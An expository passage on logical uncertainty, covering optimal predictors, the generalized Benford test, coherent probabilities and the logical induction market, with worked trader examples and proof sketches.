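Random questions make the theory much richer than the original test. Optimal predictors apply to problems that are only partly predictable, such as the primes, which Garrabrant's irreducible patterns leave out. They also behave much like ordinary probabilities. Kosoy and Appel prove, under various conditions, that optimal predictors are well calibrated, add correctly for mutually exclusive events, and multiply for events that are independent in a suitable sense. By contrast, Garrabrant and colleagues saw no reason to expect the probabilities EvOp gives a statement and its negation to add up to 1.

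Optimal predictors also exist for every distributional estimation problem, under a particular averaged notion of negligible error. The predictor receives as advice the best program of at most log j bits and runs it for j steps, but there may be no way to compute that advice.

A predictor can do without advice when it is easy to generate random questions together with their answers. One example from cryptography uses a function g that is easy to compute, hard to reverse, and never gives two inputs the same output. Each question is to predict a hard-to-guess bit of a random z from g(z). Whoever chose z knows the answer, but a fast program that sees only g(z) can do no better than to give each value of the bit probability ½. Kosoy's predictor generates many practice questions with their answers, runs the first j programs on them, and uses the program with the lowest average error. In *bounded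 solomonoff induction using optimal predictor schemes*, she extends the method to a form of Solomonoff induction.

The Benford sentences fit this framework awkwardly. In the simplest arrangement, sentence k is the only question of size k. A single bit of advice can then store its answer, so a scheme with advice can always be right. Kosoy and Appel show that a constant amount of advice never beats an optimal predictor by a noticeable margin, so a predictor without advice must match this accuracy to be optimal. Assigning each sentence probability 0.301 is therefore not optimal in this arrangement, and if fast programs cannot predict the first digits of the towers, no optimal predictor without advice exists.

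One can instead choose n at random from the numbers up to 2ᵏ and ask whether 3↑ⁿ3 begins with a 1. Logarithmic advice is too short to store so many answers. If the first digits look random to these schemes, the problem is irreducible with expectation log₁₀(2) ≈ 0.301, and every optimal predictor gives probabilities close to that value on average.

A good average score doesn't guarantee a good answer for any particular n. The earlier machine, which answers log₁₀(2) except when n is a power of 10, when it answers ½, fails Garrabrant's test. But it passes the average-case version, because only about a dozen of the first trillion numbers are powers of 10 and its mistakes barely affect the average. A predictor could even give absurd answers to a million chosen sentences out of that trillion with almost no effect on its score.

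Kosoy and Appel accept any question that can be written as a finite string of bits, but they think it is much clearer that a single sentence has a meaningful probability when a bet on it can be settled in a known amount of time. A bet on whether 7614829 is prime meets this condition. Nobody can say how long it would take to settle a bet that there are no odd perfect numbers (odd numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors), and a bet on whether some infinite set is larger than the whole numbers and smaller than the real numbers can never be settled from the ZFC axioms.

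## Undecidable sentences, coherence and logical induction

The generalized Benford test sets no standard for undecidable sentences, because irreducible patterns contain only provable and disprovable sentences. For example, a predictor can pass the test and give any probability to the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set has a size between those of the whole numbers and the real numbers.

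A predictor assigns a probability to each sentence only once, so its probability for a single sentence can't converge over time. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore say that a predictor converges to p on a sentence if its probabilities approach p as the sentence gets more and more double negations. The Benford learner converges on every provable or disprovable sentence, but it is unclear whether it converges on undecidable ones.

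The learner ends a sample at the first sentence that L cannot settle, which causes trouble with undecidable sentences. For example, L never settles any sentence in the class that contains the continuum hypothesis and its double negations, so the sample stays empty and every probability fits the class equally well. Unless a shorter class favors a particular value, all values tie and the learner answers 0. It may answer 0 to the negation of the continuum hypothesis for the same reason, as if neither could be true.

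### Coherent probabilities

The ordinary rules of probability do not allow 0 for both a sentence and its negation. Garrabrant's 2015 paper calls a function P from sentences to probabilities coherent if it meets three conditions:

1. P(φ) = 1 for every provable φ.
2. P(φ) = 0 for every disprovable φ.
3. P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) for all φ and ψ.

The other familiar rules follow from these. If φ is provable, the third condition becomes P(ψ) + P(not ψ) = 1. If φ implies ψ, then "φ and not ψ" has probability 0, so P(φ) equals P(φ and ψ), which cannot exceed P(ψ).

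A complete extension of ZFC settles every sentence, including the undecidable ones, without contradicting ZFC or itself. Choosing a complete extension at random gives each sentence a probability of being true, and these probabilities are always coherent. Yuan credits Gaifman with the theorem that every coherent function arises in this way. So a probability of 0.3 for the continuum hypothesis means that it holds in a randomly chosen extension 30% of the time.

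Coherent answers at every stage would require logical omniscience, so Garrabrant and colleagues asked only about the limits of a machine's answers. Their paper ends with two open questions: whether any machine passes the generalized Benford test and also converges on every sentence, and whether one can do so with coherent limits.

Demski's approximations already converged to coherent probabilities, and the Benford learner passed the test. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Garrabrant points out that the two requirements do not conflict, since the test concerns only provable and disprovable sentences, and coherence leaves a choice of probability only for undecidable ones. But the two methods can't be combined by simply using the learner for the first group and Demski's method for the second, because no program can determine in general which group a sentence belongs to.

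Garrabrant took a first step in July 2015 by defining inductive coherence, which applies to answers along a sequence of sentences as well as to limits. *Logical Induction* summarises its three requirements. The probability of a contradiction must tend to 0. If each sentence in an easily generated sequence implies the next, the probabilities along the sequence must converge. If exactly one sentence in each triple of a sequence is true, the sum of the three probabilities must tend to 1. For example, the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is either 1, 2 to 4, or 5 to 9, so the sum of the probabilities for these three cases must tend to 1 as n grows. A few months later, Benja Fallenstein showed that a modified version of Demski's method is inductively coherent. But inductive coherence has no requirement about frequencies, so it doesn't guarantee the right probability for any of the three cases.

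### The Benford test with gaps

In *Benford Test with Gaps*, Garrabrant considers sequences that mix decidable and undecidable sentences. Suppose that a program can quickly recognise the members of a sequence, and that fast programs cannot distinguish the members' statuses from random draws that give "true" with probability p, "false" with probability q, and "undecidable" with probability 1 − p − q. A predictor passes the Benford test with gaps if, on every such sequence, the distance between its answers and the interval from p to 1 − q tends to zero.

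The lower end of the interval, p, is what the frequency of true sentences would be if new axioms made all the undecidable sentences false, and the upper end, 1 − q, is what it would be if they made them all true. When there are no undecidable sentences, p and 1 − q are equal and the requirement is the same as in the generalized Benford test.

Garrabrant knew of no algorithm that passed. The Benford learner's sample ends at the first undecidable sentence. If a third of the sentences are undecidable, the sample contains two sentences on average and never grows.

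The interval is arguably too lenient. If p and q are both 1/3, a predictor may answer anything from 1/3 to 2/3, although half of the sentences that ZFC settles are true. A stricter test would require p/(p + q), which is 1/2 in this example. This is the fair price of a bet that is called off if the sentence is undecidable. Garrabrant proves that no predictor can always converge to this value.

The proof assumes that some predictor M does. It starts with a sequence in which each sentence is true, false or undecidable with probability one third, and then changes some of the undecidable sentences. Undecidable sentence n becomes true if M gives probabilities below 3/5 to at least n sentences in the sequence, and otherwise stays undecidable. (Garrabrant writes the new sentence as φₙ or the condition about M. Read literally, this would also turn false sentences into true ones, but his numbers assume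 that only the undecidable ones change.)

Suppose M's probabilities fall below 3/5 only finitely often, say 50 times. Then only undecidable sentences among the first 50 change. A finite number of changes doesn't affect the limit, so M must converge to ½. But then nearly all its probabilities are below 3/5, which contradicts the assumption.

So M's probabilities must fall below 3/5 infinitely often. Then every sentence that was undecidable in the previous case is true, and ZFC can prove it, because running M for long enough shows that the count has reached n. Two thirds of the sequence is true, one third is false, and none is undecidable, so M must converge to 2/3. Its probabilities are then below 3/5 only finitely often, which is another contradiction.

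The threshold 3/5 works because it lies between 1/2 and 2/3. The weaker test avoids the problem because a predictor that converges to 2/3 on this sequence leaves all but finitely many of the undecidable sentences unchanged, and 2/3 is within the allowed interval.

### A market in sentences

In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant recounts noticing in February 2016 that a predictor would pass the Benford test and have coherent limits if it met one requirement. The requirement is that no gambler who starts with limited wealth, sees the predictor's probabilities every day and bets whenever they choose can make unlimited winnings. One type of gambler can profit from a predictor that fails the Benford test, and another from a predictor whose limits are incoherent. On the same day, Garrabrant and Jessica Taylor proved that a predictor meeting the requirement exists, at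 least if the gamblers' bets vary continuously with the probabilities.

The resulting paper, *Logical Induction*, describes the predictor as a market. On each day n, every sentence has a price between 0 and 1, which is its probability. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. At a price of 0.3, anyone can buy or sell a share for 30 cents. With daily prices, one can follow the price of a single sentence over time without adding double negations.

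A theorem prover runs alongside the market. For example, on day n it might publish every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. The traders are programs that choose what to buy and sell each day, and each trader's running time on day n is polynomial in n.

A trader may hold shares in sentences that the prover has not settled, so its net worth is uncertain. On each day, it has one possible net worth for every way of making sentences true or false that is logically consistent with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these possible values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above, meaning that it risks a fixed sum and could gain any amount. A market that no polynomial-time trader exploits is called a logical inductor.

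Suppose the price of the continuum hypothesis keeps moving below 0.4 and above 0.6. A trader can buy one share when the price is below 0.4, sell it when the price is above 0.6, and gain at least 20 cents each time. It never owns more than one share, so its profit can grow without limit while its risk stays bounded. In a logical inductor, the price of every sentence must therefore converge.

The limits must also be coherent. If the prices of the continuum hypothesis and its negation converged to 0.2 and 0.3, a trader could buy one share of each for about 50 cents and be certain of $1. By doing this every day, it would make unlimited profit, although ZFC never settles either sentence. The same trade would work if both prices were 0, since the shares would be free. Similar traders would profit if the price of a provable sentence stayed below 1, or if the limits broke the third condition for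 coherence.

The market would also be exploitable if the price of the continuum hypothesis alone converged to 0. A trader could buy one share when the price falls below ½, another when it falls below ¼, another below ⅛, and so on. It would spend at most $1 in total and accumulate an unlimited number of shares. Since ZFC never refutes the hypothesis, each share could always turn out to be worth $1, so the trader's possible net worth has no upper limit. The same argument with selling shows that the price can't converge to 1. Every undecidable sentence therefore has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1.

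### A trader on the Benford sentences

Suppose a market always prices the nth Benford sentence at 0.5 on day n. A trader sells a share, receives 50 cents, and owes $1 if the sentence turns out to be true. The trader waits until the prover has settled the sentence before selling another share.

| Sentence sold | First digit | Received | Paid out | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3↑3 begins with a 1 | 2 | $0.50 | $0 | $0.50 |
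| 3↑↑3 begins with a 1 | 7 | $0.50 | $0 | $1.00 |
| 3↑↑↑3 begins with a 1 | unknown | $0.50 | $0 or $1 | $1.50 or $0.50 |

If 30.1% of the sentences the trader sells are true in the long run, then after 1,000 settled sales it has received $500 and paid out about $301, an average profit of about 19.9 cents per sale. The trader may lose money at first, but its losses are limited because it keeps gaining once the frequency is close to 0.301.

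The trader has to wait for earlier sales to settle before selling more. If it sold a share every day, the number of unsettled sales would keep increasing. With 1,000 of them, all the sentences could still be true, and the trader would then owe $500 more than it had received. This possible loss would grow without limit, so the trader would not exploit the market.

But waiting also makes the trader extremely slow. If proving the first digit of 3↑↑↑3 requires a full calculation, the proof arrives on a day whose number is a tower of trillions of threes. The trader then sells that day's Benford sentence, which contains about that number of arrows, and has to wait again.

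*Logical Induction* adds two refinements. A polynomial-time trader may not immediately detect that the prover has settled a sentence, so the trader checks for a limited number of steps each day and treats the sale as open until a check succeeds. Its trades must also vary continuously with the price. For example, it might sell nothing at 0.351 or below, a full share at 0.401 or above, and a proportional amount in between, such as half a share at 0.376.

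A similar trader can exploit any fixed error, however small. For example, if the price is above 0.302 infinitely often, a trader that sells only when the price is above 0.3015 still makes a profit on average. Traders that buy when the price is too low can profit in the same way.

### The theorem on pseudorandom frequencies

The general result needs a definition of a sequence that looks random to these traders. A weighting gives each sentence in the sequence a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must sum to infinity. In the example, the weight is the fraction of a share that the trader sells. A polynomial-time program must produce the rule for each weight, and the weight on day n may depend continuously on the market's prices up to that day.

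Let t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on be 1 for provable sentences and 0 for disprovable ones. A sequence of provable and disprovable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if

(w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₘtₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

converges to p for every such weighting. The theorem applies to sequences whose nth sentence a program can write down in time polynomial in n. If the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p, the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to p in every logical inductor.

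To prove this, suppose the price is below p − ε infinitely often. A trader buys at those prices, never holds more than one unsettled share in total, and pays at most p − ε/2 per share. Its purchases form a weighting, so the fraction of its shares that pay $1 converges to p. In the long run, its net worth is at least ε/4 times the number of shares it has bought, minus $1. The trader therefore exploits the market, which is impossible in a logical inductor.

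If the Benford sentences are pseudorandom in this sense, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to the nth one on day n converges to log₁₀(2). As with irreducible patterns, their pseudorandomness is a conjecture.

| | Irreducible pattern | Pseudorandom sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Selections | Programs that accept or reject sentence N in T(N) steps | Weights from polynomial-time rules, which can use the market's prices |
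| Required rate | Deviation below c·k(W)·√(log log m)/√m | None |
| Guarantee | The answers to sentences in the pattern converge to p | The price of the nth sentence on day n converges to p |

Each approach allows selections that the other doesn't. The 2015 definition may allow programs that run far longer than polynomial time, up to 3↑ᵏN steps. But a weighting can use the inductor's prices, which take much longer than polynomial time to compute. The theorem needs such weightings because the trader in the proof decides how much to buy based on the price.

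Unlike the Benford learner's guarantee, the theorem requires no rate of convergence, so it also covers sequences that are not irreducible patterns. Suppose a coin comes up "true" with probability 0.301 + 1/log n on flip n, for large n. The frequency converges to 0.301, but so slowly that it eventually violates the 2015 inequality. A logical inductor's price must still converge to 0.301, because the inductor's guarantee depends only on whether some trader eventually makes unlimited profit.

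A stronger version of the theorem lets the right probability change from one sentence to the next. It covers the earlier example of partly predictable sentences, each with its own clue. The prices must approach the chances that the clues indicate, even if no clue ever repeats. But the theorem is of little use for a sequence like the primes, where the chance is 1/log n. It only requires the difference between the price and 1/log n to tend to zero, and since 1/log n also tends to zero, pricing every sentence at 0 meets the requirement.

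The stronger version also covers the case that led to EvOp, in which forecasters predict the same coin more and more times before seeing the result. *Logical Induction* builds a similar sequence from remote digits of π, with blocks of 1, 10, 100 and more sentences, where the sentences in each block are all true or all false. The frequency of true sentences never converges, so the simple definition of pseudorandom excludes this sequence. The stronger theorem considers only weightings that put a limited total weight on the days between a prediction and its result, so no block can outweigh all the earlier ones and the price must converge to 0.5.

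### How the algorithm finds its prices

A logical inductor has to withstand infinitely many traders, so the algorithm in *Logical Induction* lists all the polynomial-time traders and combines them into a single trader. On day n, the combination includes the first n traders on the list. It includes many copies of each, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and the algorithm scales down any trade that could make a copy lose more than its budget.

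The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars trades at 2^−(k+b) of its normal size, so all the copies together can lose at most $2. If a trader could exploit the market, one of its copies could too. The combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited profit and lose at most $2 on the rest, so it would also exploit the market. So it is enough to find prices that the combined trader can't exploit.

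On each day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, regardless of which sentences are true. The trader's total gain over all days is then at most $1.

Such prices exist because the trades change continuously with the prices. Suppose a rule raises each sentence's price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping the price between 0 and 1. This rule is continuous, so Brouwer's fixed point theorem implies that it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, so it cannot gain. The algorithm looks for rational numbers that closely approximate these prices.

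Without continuity, the search could fail. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 0.5. At any price below 0.5 the sentence is true and worth buying, and at 0.5 or above it is false and worth selling. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5 would trade at every price. If it has to change gradually, it does neither at some price in between, and a logical inductor learns to price such sentences very close to 0.5.

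### The two questions after 2016

Logical inductors have both properties that the 2015 paper asked for. Their prices converge to the right frequency on pseudorandom sequences, and the prices of all sentences converge to a coherent limit. As in the original questions, the price on day n of a sentence with n double negations also converges to the same limit as the price of the sentence itself. This is because a trader can make a guaranteed profit of δ² whenever a sentence costs δ less than its double negation, by buying δ shares of the sentence and selling δ shares of the double negation.

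The questions as worded are harder in one respect, because the generalized Benford test allows a predictor only O(R(N)) steps on question N. The 2016 algorithm has no such limit, and its running time depends on the order in which it lists traders and possible prices. Its theorem also covers only sequences that a polynomial-time program can generate, whereas recognising an irreducible pattern may take T(N) steps. According to the 2016 paper, the same method works with faster or slower classes of traders, but the market must use more computation than the traders it simulates.

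The test with gaps is also not covered by the theorem on pseudorandom frequencies, which requires every sentence in the sequence to be provable or disprovable. In the theorem's proof, the trader's share in an undecidable sentence would never settle, so it would permanently use up part of the trader's limit.

In other ways, logical inductors do much more than the 2015 questions required. For each n, exactly one of the nine sentences "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is d" is true, so their prices on day n must add up to nearly 1 for large n. This holds whether or not the digits follow Benford's law. If the sum were often 1.1, a trader could sell one share of each sentence for $1.10 in total and pay out exactly $1.

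Logical inductors can also learn from relationships between different kinds of sentence. In the discussion below Yuan's post, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's co-authors, explained that if two easily listed sequences of hard sentences usually agree in truth value, the prices will come to reflect this. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians use take such a precise form. The argument from ordinary powers of 3 to the towers doesn't, because the nth power and the nth tower needn't begin with the same digit. The two sequences share only their presumed frequencies. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the price will reach 0.301 before the prover has settled many of the towers themselves.

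### Running time and convergence

*Logical Induction* describes the algorithm as a theoretical model not intended for practical use. The algorithm searches for prices by brute force, checking each candidate against every way the traded sentences could turn out. With 20 sentences there are about a million possible outcomes, and even prices restricted to whole cents give more than 10⁴⁰ candidates. The accuracy required also doubles every day.

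The convergence has no computable rate, for the same reason as in the Benford test. The definition also doesn't constrain prices on any particular day, so if someone set every price to 0 on day 23 and restored the market the next day, it would still be a logical inductor. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, an abridged version of the paper, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) add that how a logical inductor updates its probabilities is not very transparent.

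The 2016 paper leaves open how much a shorter running time would slow convergence. Allowing only linear-time traders would reduce the computation the market needs, but the market would miss patterns that take longer to detect. The paper suggests an experiment with very fast traders in a limited area of mathematics, using standard approximation methods to find nearly stable prices. Whether such a system would learn logical patterns well had not been tested.

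The criterion is still used as a theoretical model. Levine's survey for mathematicians, *Math for AI safety* (2026), applies it to programs that can read each other's code and must decide whether to cooperate. One program may be unable to prove in time what the other will do, and logical induction gives a precise way to assign a probability while the search for a proof continues.
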